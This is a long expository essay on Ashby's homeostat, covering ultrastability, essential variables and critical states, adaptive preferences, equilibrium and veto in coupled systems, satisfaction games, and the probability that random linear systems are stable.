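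The machine is also difficult to use as a test of the theory. Ashby said that he wanted to copy the living brain, including its failures, so a failure that animals share counted in the homeostat's favour. By this standard, both a success and a failure can support the theory. A failure that animals do not share could count against it, and Ashby named two, the homeostat's all-or-nothing trials and its lack of any memory for old adaptations. He concluded that a brain must have something more than the homeostat has.

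### Turing, the press and the Macy conference

In November 1946 the mathematician Alan Turing, who was working on an early digital computer called the ACE, advised Ashby to run his experiments on it "instead of building a special machine". The letter is on ashby.info, the online archive of Ashby's papers. Greif (2018) quotes Turing's reason in *The Action of the Brain*. A computer with suitable instructions can model any other machine, so the ACE could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them as Ashby had described, which Turing had already been hoping to make it do.

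Ashby went ahead anyway. He later wrote to Turing that the homeostat was built and that he thought the ACE could imitate it, according to Archives Hub's summary of the letter.

Greif argues that a physical machine suited Ashby's question better than it would have suited Turing's. Turing tended to treat a learning system as self-contained, with an experimenter supplying its input, whereas Ashby wanted to show a system coping with a real and changeable environment. The glass fibre is probably the best example in Ashby's favour, because he could add it without first working out how it would change the equations. But the fibre only keeps x₁ and x₂ equal, which a programmer could add in a line. Turing was right that a simulation would do, but the hardware was more convincing to watch, and in 1946 the ACE did not yet exist.

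In January 1949, *Time* called the homeostat "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man". Ashby had encouraged such claims a month earlier by speculating in *Electronic Engineering* that a perfected version might one day play chess with more subtlety than its designer.

In March 1952 Ashby presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics, one of a series that brought together mathematicians, engineers, psychiatrists and anthropologists. Venturelli (2016), in *Historia y epistemología de la cibernética temprana*, describes a very sceptical reception. Henry Quastler, Walter Pitts and Julian Bigelow asked sarcastically whether Ashby would claim that random search, or Brownian motion, was an organism's best way to find new solutions. Bigelow also questioned whether finding an equilibrium by chance is at all comparable to learning.

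In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby had already conceded part of Bigelow's point. An observer who counts the uniselectors among the variables sees the homeostat run to equilibrium like any other stable system. But the homeostat, like the ultrastable autopilot, can recover from a reversed connection, which an ordinary stable system cannot do.

That is a good answer to the charge that the homeostat does nothing special, but a weaker one on the question of learning. Ashby claimed only a rudimentary form of learning for the machine, on the grounds that it behaves differently after a search and the new behaviour fits the new conditions. Unlike a rat, though, the homeostat does not get quicker at solving a problem when it meets the same one repeatedly.

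Ashby knew the limits of random search. When he worked out how long a system would take to find one setting that suited many environments, he wrote, "Evidently our brains do not use this method". Venturelli reads the homeostat as an existence proof that a machine with no purpose built into it can come to behave as though it had one. On this reading, the uniselectors are not a theory of how nerve cells work, and the sarcasm at the conference was misdirected. But an existence proof cannot support Ashby's stronger claim that living things *must* be ultrastable.

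In the discussion after his talk, Ashby told the conference that an adequate theory of the brain required an adequate theory of the environment, and that the environment deserved almost as much attention as the nervous system. His machine included an environment by design, since each unit's environment was the other three units.

### Later versions

Ashby took the homeostat to the University of Illinois in 1961 and left it there when he retired. According to Jill Ashby, a flood damaged it soon afterwards. Most later versions have been simulations, as Turing had suggested.

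In *Homeostats for the 21st Century?*, Franchi (2013) simulated the original device, with its two feedback loops and random switching. The simulations confirmed Ashby's overall results, although Franchi concluded that Ashby's claims about how well the machine adapts "need to be slightly weakened". This support is useful because it doesn't depend on which tracings Ashby chose to print.

Franchi also concluded that life, on Ashby's view, is "heteronomous", or governed from outside. On this interpretation, a homeostat is a sleeping machine that acts only when something disturbs it. Replies in the same journal disagreed about this conclusion. Froese (2013), in *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, accepted the interpretation and criticized Ashby for it, because living things actively pursue goals. Egbert (2013), in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within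 Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, objected that staying within limits takes continual activity. Harvey (2013), in *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby*, similarly distinguished the steadiness of what an organism regulates from the organism's activity. According to another reply, *Interpreting Ashby*, the second edition of *Design for a Brain* supports Franchi's interpretation, but the first allows the opposite one.

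The homeostat's hardware supports Egbert and Harvey's view. In a settled homeostat the uniselectors are idle, but the coils still resist any push on a magnet, so "sleeping" describes only the slow loop. A joint equilibrium may therefore require constant effort from the systems in it, even though none of them is changing its parameters.

Ashby had also imagined a homeostat that could move about and look for light. Battle (2015) built one and described it in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. Simulations had suggested that two unconnected units would be enough, and Battle wanted to know whether this would hold for a real robot. Each unit drove one of the robot's two motors, and four photocells detected the light from a single lamp. The units could affect each other only by moving the robot, which changed the light falling on the photocells.

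The robot checked its limits every three seconds. If the light was too dim, or a motor was stuck at full power, it drew new random weights for the connections from its photocells. Battle counted a set of weights as stable if it lasted for a minute, or twenty checks. The robot also had help that Ashby's machine lacked. If it hit the lamp, it backed away for a second before drawing new weights, and if it strayed too far, a separate routine returned it to a set distance and direction.

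The robot found many stable solutions, and in a lot of them it spun on the spot. In the most interesting one, it drove backwards around the lamp, anticlockwise, about once every 6.7 seconds, and the light never fell below the minimum in the half-minute that Battle plotted. Battle took this orbit as confirmation that the two-unit design carries over from simulation to a physical robot. It shows that the design can work, though a minute is a short test.

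Di Paolo's simulated robot found its light again after its sensors were swapped, which is closer to what a builder would want. The swap is the same kind of disturbance as Ashby's reversed commutator.

Battle called the spinning solutions "degenerate" because the aim was a robot that sought the light. They still met Ashby's definition of adaptation. A robot that spins in a bright enough spot keeps its light level steady and its motors within bounds, and only the light level and the motors could make it change.

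## Essential variables: what triggers change and what goes unnoticed

Spinning disappointed Battle but did his robot no harm. An animal in the same position may come to serious harm, because harm does not always trigger a change in its behaviour.

The fish tank example involves four things that are easy to confuse. Temperature is an essential variable because the fish need water at a suitable temperature. The limit of harm is 5° from that temperature, where the fish die. The critical state is 3° from it, where the switch starts to draw new settings. The fish may also have a preference, and swim to the warmer of two tanks when both are safe.

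Only the critical state affects the switch. Suppose the switch happens to select a k of 0.001 per hour. The water will then take about a month to get from 3° off to 1.5° off. However unpleasant that month is for the fish, the switch will stay where it is.

### A separate place for essential variables

The homeostat has critical states, but reaching one does a unit no harm. A magnet at 60° closes its unit's relay, but it is in no worse condition than one at 10°. The magnet's angle also produces the unit's output, so the trigger for change is part of the unit's own behaviour.

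In the revised edition of *Design for a Brain*, Ashby drew the essential variables separately from the reacting part that produces the animal's behaviour. In the arrangement that Di Paolo calls realistic, only the environment acts on these variables. A cat can then leap across the room without triggering its slow loop, as long as it doesn't land in the fire, but a hot coal rolling against it can trigger the loop even when the cat is lying still. In a homeostat unit, by contrast, a wide swing of the magnet itself counts as a failure.

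When two animals share an environment, each can push the other's essential variables outside their limits, or keep them within those limits, by altering it. Ashby's training experiment came close to this arrangement, because the trainer watched magnets 1 and 2 and applied the punishment to magnet 3.

Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the animal, and in what sense the variable was essential if the animal survives. Part of the answer is that Ashby places a margin between the critical states and the limits of harm. An animal can cross a critical state and live if it finds a better field before it reaches the limit.

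Whether the margin is wide enough depends on how fast the error grows. Suppose the tank's switch waits an hour between draws. The water is 3° off when the first draw comes, and any k below about −0.51 will take it past 5° within the hour, so about one tank in four loses its fish on the first draw. If the switch waits only six minutes, five of the worst possible draws in a row would leave the water 4.95° off and the fish alive. But a switch that redraws too quickly, like a uniselector that steps too quickly, may discard good settings.

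Di Paolo attributes the rest of the puzzle to equating adaptation with survival. Animals often change their behaviour when nothing threatens their lives. Ashby quotes the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who gave some ducklings a tin of water every morning and on the sixth morning gave them the tin dry. They made washing motions in it for about ten minutes. The next day they soon gave up, and the day after that they walked up to the tin and left. Continuing to wash in the dry tin would hardly have endangered them. Ashby could reply that the absence of a reward acts as a punishment, but "punishment" would then cover much more than danger.

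### Harm without a trigger

Ashby listed several ways an ultrastable system can fail, and some of these are failures of the trigger. If the critical states are in the wrong place, the system may pursue the wrong goal, or do nothing while an essential variable approaches its limit. Animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter. They have no defence against a poison without taste or smell, since it stimulates no nerve strongly enough to interrupt chewing and swallowing. The bitterness itself is harmless, but it works as a critical state because the animal tastes it before the poison does any damage.

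Ashby's most striking case is a seven-year-old girl, described by Boyd and Nie, who seemed healthy but could not feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and an X-ray showed a recent fracture and dislocation. She showed no sign of pain when the doctors reset it without an anaesthetic. Three months later she injured her other elbow in the same way. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she had torn the skin off her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

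The kitten learns about fire because a burn hurts. The girl's skin had the same limit of harm as any other child's, but she had no critical state to trigger a change in her behavior before that limit was reached. Her mother's ability to smell the burn served as a substitute, though only after the burn had begun. A second party can therefore partly replace a missing trigger, if it is paying attention and has some reason to care.

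A trigger can also switch off too soon. Ashby mentions experiments on thirsty dogs whose swallowed water ran out through an opening in the gullet before it reached the stomach. The dogs drank roughly the amount they lacked and then stopped, although their bodies had received none of it. Drinking was enough, at least for a while, to end the behaviour that the lack of water had started, so the fact that the dogs had stopped did not show that they had enough water.

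Sudden dangers are even harder for the homeostat to handle. Ashby imagined connecting it to a relay that, in one arbitrarily chosen state, would release a powerful spring and drag the magnets away from the centre. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because nothing is abnormal until the spring is released. Lowering the critical angle from 45° to 30° would help only if the triggering state lay further out than 30°.

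Hunters and trappers depend on this weakness. A stalking cat keeps its prey's surroundings peaceful for as long as possible, then attacks suddenly. People who poison vermin have to make the first dose lethal, or the survivors may learn to avoid the poison. The spring is bad luck, but the cat is adjusting its behaviour to the mouse's critical states. If two systems adapt to each other, one may find a behaviour that harms the other without triggering the other's slow loop.

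### Who sets the limits

In animals, natural selection determines both the essential variables and the critical states. The Cybernetics Society reproduces aphorisms from Ashby's card index. One describes a species' goals as whatever natural selection has driven it to, and another reads, "A computer knows no ethics, only its set goal."

Goals that come from selection or from a designer need not benefit the individual. Selection favours behaviour that leaves descendants, including behaviour that endangers a parent. A designer can give a machine any goal without changing its critical states.

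Ashby showed this with arithmetic. Suppose that an ultrastable system has critical states at 0 and 10 and acts on an outside quantity a. A converter sends the system the signal 5a − 20. The signal stays between 0 and 10 only while a is between 4 and 6, so the system keeps changing its field until it holds a near 5. If someone replaces the converter with one that transmits 5a + 5, the same system will hold a near 0. In Ashby's other example, a machine that seeks light will seek red places if its sensor has a red filter, and green places if the filter is green.

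Di Paolo's simulated robot depended on a signal of this indirect kind. The limits applied to the activity levels of its artificial neurons, which in themselves have nothing to do with finding a light. Artificial evolution had selected the robot both for approaching the light and for staying internally stable. If its neurons had been equally stable in the dark, nothing would have driven it back to the light after its sensors were swapped.

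Some biologists and philosophers object that a system with limits of this sort has no concerns of its own. Many of them start from autopoiesis, or self-production, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for the way a living system makes its own parts. A cell falls apart if it stops rebuilding the membrane and enzymes that keep it going, whereas a homeostat can be left unplugged for a year and still be a homeostat. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish systems that constitute their own identity, as all organisms do, from systems whose identity a designer imposes. Froese went further in *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, arguing that control from outside is also central to computationalism, the view of the mind as computation, and explains why it has failed to produce lifelike agents.

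These writers disagree about how much their tradition owes to Ashby. In "Life after Ashby" (2010), Tom Froese and John Stewart read autopoietic theory as continuing Ashby's framework, including the idea that a system's material is irrelevant. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, reply that the two are incompatible. Ashby described fixed components that pass from one state to another, whereas Maturana and Varela described processes that keep replacing their own components. Bich and Arnellos borrow a distinction between operation and maintenance from the embryologist Paul Weiss, and find only operation in Ashby. They also concede that autopoietic theory leaves adaptive interaction, which Ashby worked out, underdeveloped.

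Egbert defends Ashby in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* by arguing that Ashby used the homeostat to investigate adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it. Ashby's results therefore neither support nor contradict modern theories of autonomy.

That seems right, but it leaves open whether a machine like the homeostat has anything at stake. The problem can't be only that its critical states were set from outside, because evolution set an animal's critical states before the animal existed. The more important difference is that an animal's limit of harm doesn't depend on what it detects or what anyone wants. The girl's lack of pain was a defect because the stove burned her whether she felt it or not. If a homeostat's relay fails to close at 45°, that is a defect only to someone who wants the magnets near the centre.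 The homeostat gains nothing by settling, so any benefit goes to its operator. A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own parts would be a harder case.

Survival may also be too narrow a basis for an organism's concerns. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits can count as autonomous identities beyond that of the organism. A smoking habit, for example, can sustain itself under conditions that are bad for the smoker. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for standards of success and failure in how an agent's goals and movements fit together. They apply this to a well-known mistake in infants, who often keep reaching for a toy where they have repeatedly found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. The infant fails at what it is trying to do, although no essential variable is close to its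 limit.

### When distress fades

People can also come to accept what they once found intolerable, and sometimes they are right to, because the harm has lessened. Someone who moves to a sunny country may burn less over time because their skin produces more pigment, which lets less light reach its deeper layers. But a mill worker who hated the noise in the first week may hardly notice it after ten years, even though it is still damaging their hearing. Similarly, a person who leaves their reasoning to an AI system might feel no discomfort as their ability to reason declines.

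The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe one way distress fades. The fox can't reach the grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought that this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the pain of an unreachable desire. His account covers only this process, not whether the fox would be better off with the grapes.

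Ashby's mechanism suggests why this outcome could be common. An ultrastable system keeps the first change that brings relief, and if it can alter its own wants, giving one up brings relief just as getting the grapes does. Suppose a distressed person is equally likely, at each trial, to try satisfying a want or abandoning it. If attempts to satisfy it work one time in ten and attempts to abandon it one time in two, the search will end with the person abandoning the want five times out of six.

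Elster objected that preferences formed this way are not autonomous. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* explains that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had another worry, that such preferences make satisfaction a poor measure of how well people are doing. Sen pointed out that what seems feasible affects both what people dare to want and what it hurts them to go without. Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) discusses how women may learn to expect little where they have few options. A government that counted only complaints could mistake long deprivation for contentment. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at what people are able to do and be, which is closer to measuring an essential variable directly than to waiting for a critical state.

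Officials, or anyone else with power, could dismiss what people want by saying that those people have merely adapted to their circumstances. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* raises this danger as an objection to theories that define well-being as the satisfaction of desires and then tighten the test for which desires count. A stricter test makes it easier to justify policies that override people's actual desires. The most demanding version relies on preferences so idealised that no planner could use them in practice.

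The Stoics and Epicureans recommended fitting one's desires to what one can have, and a fox that cannot reach the grapes is probably better off not craving them. Breakey notes that few critics would disregard adapted preferences altogether.

The objection limits what anyone may do with the argument, but the fact that someone is no longer distressed still doesn't show that they are well off. The mill worker's calm is poor evidence about their hearing compared with a hearing test. The test gives a doctor grounds to warn the worker and perhaps to demand quieter machines, but it doesn't show that the worker is wrong to want the job. Where no such measurement exists, as with someone who has given up an ambition, an outsider has much weaker grounds for claiming to know better.

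We can test an adapted preference without overruling anyone by offering what was previously out of reach. If the fox has a ladder and still leaves the grapes alone, that is some evidence that it doesn't want them, though old habits may persist for a while. But somebody else has to bring the ladder, because a fox that no longer minds has stopped searching, and nothing in Ashby's slow loop would restart the search just because the grapes had come within reach.

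## Equilibrium in a coupled whole: each part's veto and its limits

Once the fox stops searching, the fox and the vine are at rest together, and neither will change unless something else disturbs them. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby proved a short theorem about what rest in a whole implies for its parts. This is the closest he came to stating what a joint equilibrium guarantees to each party.

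### The theorem

Suppose two systems, A and B, are coupled, so that the state of each sets the conditions in which the other runs. The theorem is that the whole is at equilibrium if and only if each part is at equilibrium in the conditions the other provides.

To prove it, let p be the state of A and q the state of B. A's next state depends on both, so call it F(p, q), and call B's next state G(p, q). The state of the whole is the pair (p, q).

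Suppose first that the whole is at equilibrium. Then neither p nor q changes. Since q sets A's conditions, those conditions are constant, and A stays at p under them. In symbols, F(p, q) = p. By the same reasoning, G(p, q) = q.

Now suppose that F(p, q) = p and G(p, q) = q. Then the next state of the whole, (F(p, q), G(p, q)), is also (p, q). Neither part moves, so neither alters the other's conditions, and the whole stays at (p, q). The same proof works for any number of parts.

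This mostly spells out what it means for a pair to stay the same, but the phrase about conditions is important. Two playing cards can stand by leaning against each other, although either would fall without the other. We can't infer from the standing pair that either card could stand alone.

The theorem also concerns equilibrium, which is weaker than stability. The two rooms whose thermostats drove each other's temperatures up show the difference. When both rooms are at exactly their normal temperature, each is at equilibrium given the other, and so is the pair, but the smallest disturbance still sends both temperatures climbing.

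### A veto over rest

Ashby restated the theorem to make it more vivid. Suppose that B's present state gives A conditions in which A would stay put. If B is not at equilibrium itself, it moves, which changes A's conditions and will probably set A moving again. In Ashby's wording, A has "proposed" a state of equilibrium, and B has refused it. Every part therefore has a power of veto over the equilibria of the whole.

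In one of Ashby's exercises, one part always vetoes the proposed equilibrium. The task is to couple three systems so that the whole can rest with all three variables at zero. The second variable's next value is 2βy + 3, where y is its current value and the other two systems may set β however they like. When y is zero, the next value is 3 whatever β is, so no coupling can make that state an equilibrium.

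In Ashby's sense, a part vetoes the status quo by continuing to change, and the veto lasts only as long as the part keeps changing. The veto does not determine what comes next. The word can mislead because a political veto usually preserves the status quo, so a country that vetoes a resolution can carry on as before.

### The homeostat as a vetoer

Ashby used this idea to explain the homeostat, which he divided into two parts. Part A is the four magnets acting on one another. Part B is a relay and the four uniselectors, which together have 2 × 25⁴ = 781,250 states. The uniselectors keep stepping while the relay is closed, so no state of B is an equilibrium then. They stay where they are when it is open, which makes every state of B an equilibrium.

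On its own, part A can come to rest in a bad state. If the settings make its four magnets swing outwards, they go as far as they can and stay there, where the equations for their motion no longer apply. With B attached, such a state is not an equilibrium of the whole, because the relay closes and the uniselectors step. If the whole machine is at rest, B must be at rest, so the relay must be open and the magnets at or near their central positions.

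Ashby simplified the machine by giving it a single relay that moves all four uniselectors, whereas the real homeostat has a separate relay for each unit. Both designs guarantee the same thing once the machine is at rest, but they search differently. When a magnet swings too far, a shared relay changes the settings of every unit, while a separate relay changes only those of the magnet's own unit.

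### A unit with two partners

*Design for a Brain* builds this separation into its definition of a "multistable" system, which consists of many ultrastable systems joined through their main variables. Each of these variables may stay constant for part of the time. The critical states of each step-mechanism depend only on the main variables of its own subsystem, and a jump in the step-mechanism directly changes only that subsystem.

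Ashby claimed that subsystems adapt to each other "in exactly the same way as animal adapts to environment". Two joined subsystems form a larger ultrastable system, which searches as a whole for a terminal field. An observer who draws a line between them sees each adapting to the other. This fits a remark in the revised edition, quoted by Šekrst, that the division between organism and environment "becomes vague" if we look only at how the system functions.

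He then asked what happens to a subsystem that meets two partners in turn. As with two alternating environments, only a setting that is stable with both partners can last. If the three subsystems sometimes meet in pairs and sometimes all together, the final settings must be stable in every arrangement that occurs.

He tested this on the homeostat by connecting unit 1 to units 2 and 3, which were not connected to each other. He put bars across the troughs of units 2 and 3 so that their magnets could move to only one side of the centre. As a result, unit 1 interacted only with unit 2 when unit 1's magnet was on one side, and only with unit 3 when it was on the other. Unit 1 acted on units 2 and 3 through fixed connections, and its uniselector controlled how it responded to them.

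When Ashby switched the machine on, units 1 and 2 were unstable together. The uniselector stepped to a setting stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3, and then to one stable with unit 3 but not with unit 2. The third setting failed too. The fourth was stable with both, and the uniselector stopped. Four steps is the average the theory predicts if half of all settings are stable with each partner, independently of the other, though one run can't confirm an average.

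Only unit 1 adapted in this experiment, but its partners also ended up in a stable arrangement. When a pair of interacting units is unstable, both magnets usually swing outwards, so unit 1's relay responded to instability that affected its partners as well. Ashby described the result of such adaptation as co-ordination towards a "common end", which was to keep both subsystems inside their critical states. That description fits the homeostat well because instability spreads from unit to unit, but it may not fit two animals, since one could be in trouble while the other is comfortable.

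### Equilibria that nobody would choose

Ashby warned that stability is not always good. Petrol that has caught fire stays alight and flares up again if something partly puts it out. This is a stable state in the ordinary sense, but a fireman would call it highly undesirable.

His other example was causalgia, a severe pain without visible cause that can follow the partial cutting of a nerve. According to the explanation he accepted, impulses in the outgoing fibres leak into the incoming ones at the injury, travel to the spinal cord and come back out, forming a loop. The loop has two stable states, a comfortable one with few impulses and an extremely painful one with as many as the nerve can carry. Ashby compared it to a top-heavy see-saw, which rests with either end down but never level.

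If this explanation is right, the patient has plenty of triggers. Pain is about as strong a trigger as an animal has, and it may drive the patient to try one posture or remedy after another, but the loop changes only if one of them happens to affect it. Until then, the theorem holds because the patient's whole body is not at equilibrium, but this does not relieve the pain.

Ashby also called "equilibrium" and "stability" shorthand, and advised readers to be prepared to replace them with the actual facts about a system's states. This is good advice for a coupled pair, because "the pair has settled" leaves out where each party has settled.

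### Two units and a steady push

A pair of units can illustrate the difference. Let x and y be their essential variables, and suppose that each must stay between −1 and 1. They follow the equations

dx/dt = −x + ay and dy/dt = −y + bx + 2.

Here a is how strongly unit 1 responds to unit 2, and b is how strongly unit 2 responds to unit 1. The constant 2 is a steady push on unit 2, like strong sun on the window of one of two connected rooms. The homeostat's equations had no such constant, so all its magnets could rest at the centre.

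At rest, both rates of change are zero, so x = ay and y = bx + 2. Substituting the first into the second gives

y = 2/(1 − ab) and x = 2a/(1 − ab).

If a = −0.2 and b = 0.5, then ab = −0.1, so y is 1.82 and x is −0.36. The pair is stable because ab is less than 1, and it returns to these values after any push. Each unit is at equilibrium in the conditions the other provides, but unit 2 is far out of bounds.

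Suppose only unit 1 has a trigger, which draws a new value of a whenever x goes out of bounds. Since x is −0.36, which is within bounds, the trigger never operates. Unit 2 cannot change b, so the pair stays where it is indefinitely.

Unit 2 now gets a trigger too, which draws a new b at random between −1 and 1 whenever y is out of bounds, and the pair has time to settle between draws. With a still at −0.2, y comes to rest at 2/(1 + 0.2b), which is 1.67 at best, when b is 1, and 2.5 at worst, when b is −1. x rests between −0.5 and −0.33. Even while the units move between resting places, x never drops below −0.5, so bx can cancel at most 0.5 of the push, and y cannot fall below 1.5.

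Unit 2 therefore keeps searching forever, and unit 1 is never disturbed. As Ashby described, the veto prevents the whole from coming to rest with unit 2 out of bounds, but this does not help unit 2. Averaged over all its possible draws, y rests at about 2.03, slightly further out than the 1.82 where it stood before unit 2 had a trigger.

With b between −1 and 1 and x within its limits, bx can cancel at most 1 of the push, so this pair can at best leave y right at its limit. Widening the range of b doesn't solve the problem. If unit 2 can draw any b between −2 and 2, a good arrangement exists. For example, a = −0.8 and b = 2 give x = −0.62 and y = 0.77, but unit 2 cannot reach this arrangement alone. While a is −0.2, y never rests below 1.43, but x never goes beyond −0.67, which is within its limits, so unit 1 never draws a new a.

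Ashby noticed that a search could get trapped among bad states. To make this unlikely, he suggested giving the vetoing part many states and ensuring that it can get from any one to any other. Unit 2 already has many states, since b can take any value between −2 and 2, but it has no way to change a.

With the single relay of Ashby's simplified homeostat, either unit going out of bounds would cause new draws for both. If a is drawn between −1 and 1 and b between −2 and 2, both units are within bounds whenever ab is −1 or lower, which happens in about one draw in thirteen. The pair that never settles with separate triggers would therefore settle after about thirteen draws on average with a shared one. With separate triggers, unit 2 can only prevent the pair from resting, while a shared trigger would also give it some influence over its partner's settings. In the real homeostat, which has separate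 relays, a unit gets that influence only by disturbing its partner enough to trigger a search.

### Satisfied and unsatisfied players

Engineers later studied the same problem as a type of game that Ashby had sketched in 1956. Players keep their strategy if their payoff is acceptable and change it if the payoff falls below a critical value. In *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (2011), Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues applied the idea to radio devices that share frequencies and interfere with one another. Each device is satisfied if it gets its minimum data rate, whether or not the others get theirs. In a "satisfaction equilibrium", every device meets its own requirement given what the others are doing.

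The devices can search for such an equilibrium much as the homeostat does. Each device keeps its setting while it is satisfied and otherwise tries others at random, so it needs only one bit of information, whether it is satisfied.

*Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) discusses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which some players are unsatisfied but cannot become satisfied by changing alone. Unit 2 is in this position whatever b it draws. If a player scores one for being satisfied and zero otherwise, these outcomes are the game's Nash equilibria, where no player can do better by changing only its own action. A player who reasons this way will stop changing, but Unit 2 continues because its trigger fires whenever y is out of bounds, whether or not another b would help. Rest in a fully triggered pair therefore guarantees more than a Nash equilibrium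 does, but the pair may never come to rest.

White and colleagues also describe a "clipping action", one that satisfies a player whatever the others do. If the action makes it impossible to satisfy someone else, the search may never reach a state that satisfies everyone. Unit 1's setting of −0.2 is an example. A suggested remedy is to let satisfied players change as well. In a homeostat, this would mean stepping a uniselector while its magnet was still central. The system would then no longer keep a setting that works, which is the main advantage of ultrastability.

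The same trouble occurs in systems other than radios and with more than two units. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) proves that, when only unsatisfied players change strategy, the search is certain to reach a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in only one class of games. In every other game, there are some starting points from which it never reaches one.

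### What the veto proves

The claim that each party "keeps its essential variables in bounds" has two readings. The first is that once the pair has settled, meaning neither party is changing any more, the essential variables of both are within their limits. Ashby's argument proves this for any party that has a working trigger of its own, because if such a party's essential variables were out of bounds, its step-mechanisms would still be changing and the pair would not have settled.

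The trigger must operate at every value beyond the party's limits, and the step-mechanisms must keep changing as long as it operates. The limits must also stay fixed, since otherwise a party could stop changing by widening them. A party that lacks a trigger for some harm, like the girl who could not feel the stove, has no guarantee against that harm. But the proof does not require the other party to be well disposed, or even to have a trigger.

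Ashby applied the veto only to states of equilibrium and set cycles aside. The first reading also covers cycles if "settled" means that the step-mechanisms have permanently stopped changing. Battle's robot, for example, kept circling its lamp. If its weights never changed again, its light level and motors would have to pass every later check.

On the second reading, each party can bring its essential variables within limits, or eventually will. The theorem does not prove this, and unit 2 is a counterexample. This reading holds only if some arrangement suits both parties and the search can reach it. If reaching it requires one party to change, something must disturb that party enough to make it search. A party that cannot affect its partner, or affects it too slowly, cannot cause that disturbance in time.

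## Whether a joint equilibrium exists and how long it takes to find

A search can end well for both parties only if some arrangement suits them both and they find it in time. Two parts that are each stable alone can be unstable when joined, as with the two rooms that overheated each other. Three parts can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable.

Ashby gave an example with the same kind of equations as the homeostat's:

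dx/dt = −3x − 2y + 2z

dy/dt = −6x − 5y + 6z

dz/dt = −5x + 2y − 4z.

The nine weights form a *matrix*, a grid with one row for each equation. The weights on its diagonal, −3, −5 and −4, are each variable's effect on itself. All three are negative, so each variable returns to zero if the other two stay at zero.

Two variables are stable together if their diagonal weights have a negative sum and their determinant is positive. The determinant is the product of the diagonal weights minus the product of the other two weights. It is (−3)(−5) − (−2)(−6) = 3 for x and y, 22 for x and z, and 8 for y and z. Every pair is therefore stable while the third variable stays at zero.

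The determinant of the whole matrix is the product of the three rates at which the system's solutions grow or shrink. This product is negative in any stable system of three variables, but here it is +10, so the system is unstable. One rate is about +0.27, so a small deviation doubles roughly every two and a half units of time. Testing the parts singly and in pairs would not reveal this instability.

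Another of Ashby's examples is stable until one of its variables stops moving:

dx/dt = 6x + 5y − 10z

dy/dt = −4x − 3y − z

dz/dt = 4x + 2y − 6z.

By itself, a deviation in x would keep growing, but a rise in x also raises z, which pushes x back down. If something holds z fixed, deviations in the remaining pair grow at rates 1 and 2. One party can thus unsettle the others if it stops responding to them, even though their own rules have not changed. A party that keeps responding but stops changing its parameters does not have this effect, because its row of weights stays the same.

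A party can also do this without stopping completely. Ashby noted that making one variable steadier in itself may make the whole unstable, and a simple pair shows why:

dx/dt = −ax + 3y and dy/dt = −2x + y.

The variable y would diverge without the response of x. The pair is stable when a is between 1 and 6. When a is above 6, x returns to zero so strongly that it no longer moves far enough to keep y from diverging.

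Conversely, Ashby joined two systems that were each unstable alone and got a stable whole. The stability of the parts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the stability of the whole.

### The odds in a random system

Ashby also wanted to know how often a system would be stable if nobody had designed it. He filled matrices with whole numbers between −9 and 9 from a table of random numbers and tested each matrix for stability. The work grew roughly with the fifth power of the number of variables, so he could test only small systems.

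A system of two variables has a 1/4 chance of being stable if each weight is as likely to be positive as negative. Let the rows of its matrix be (a, b) and (c, d). The system is stable if the determinant, ad − bc, is positive and a + d is negative. Reversing the signs of a and c reverses the sign of the determinant, and the reversed matrix is as likely to come up as the original, so half of all matrices have a positive determinant. Reversing all four signs leaves the determinant unchanged but reverses the sign of a + d, so half of the matrices with a positive determinant are stable.

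The pair is more likely to be stable if each part corrects itself, because a and d are then both negative, which makes a + d negative and ad positive. Half the time b and c have opposite signs, which makes bc negative and the pair stable. Otherwise bc is positive, and the pair is stable if ad is larger than bc. This happens in half of these cases if all four weights come from the same range of sizes, so the chance of stability is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

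Cima, Gasull and Mañosa (2021), in *Stability index of linear random dynamical systems*, estimated the chance of stability in larger systems by drawing 100 million matrices of each size, with weights from a bell curve centred on zero. Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, ran a smaller computer study under Ashby's guidance, in which every diagonal weight was negative. Both sets of results are below, with Gardner's in the last column.

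| Variables | Random diagonal | Negative diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 55% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.29% | – |
| 7 | 0.06% | – |

Gardner's figures here are for systems in which every variable acts on every other. The five-variable figure is rough because it comes from only 36 matrices.

Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the Synthesis of General Systems*, extended Ashby's work and found that the chance of stability falls exponentially as variables are added. Cima and colleagues estimate that it falls even faster. In their estimates, adding a second variable halves the chance, and adding a seventh divides it by more than four. Ashby had concluded from much less evidence that anyone dealing with a large system should expect it to be unstable until someone shows otherwise.

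Two parties usually have more than two variables between them. If each has five and all ten interact, the pair is a ten-variable system. Cima and colleagues put the chance of stability for ten variables at zero, to five decimal places.

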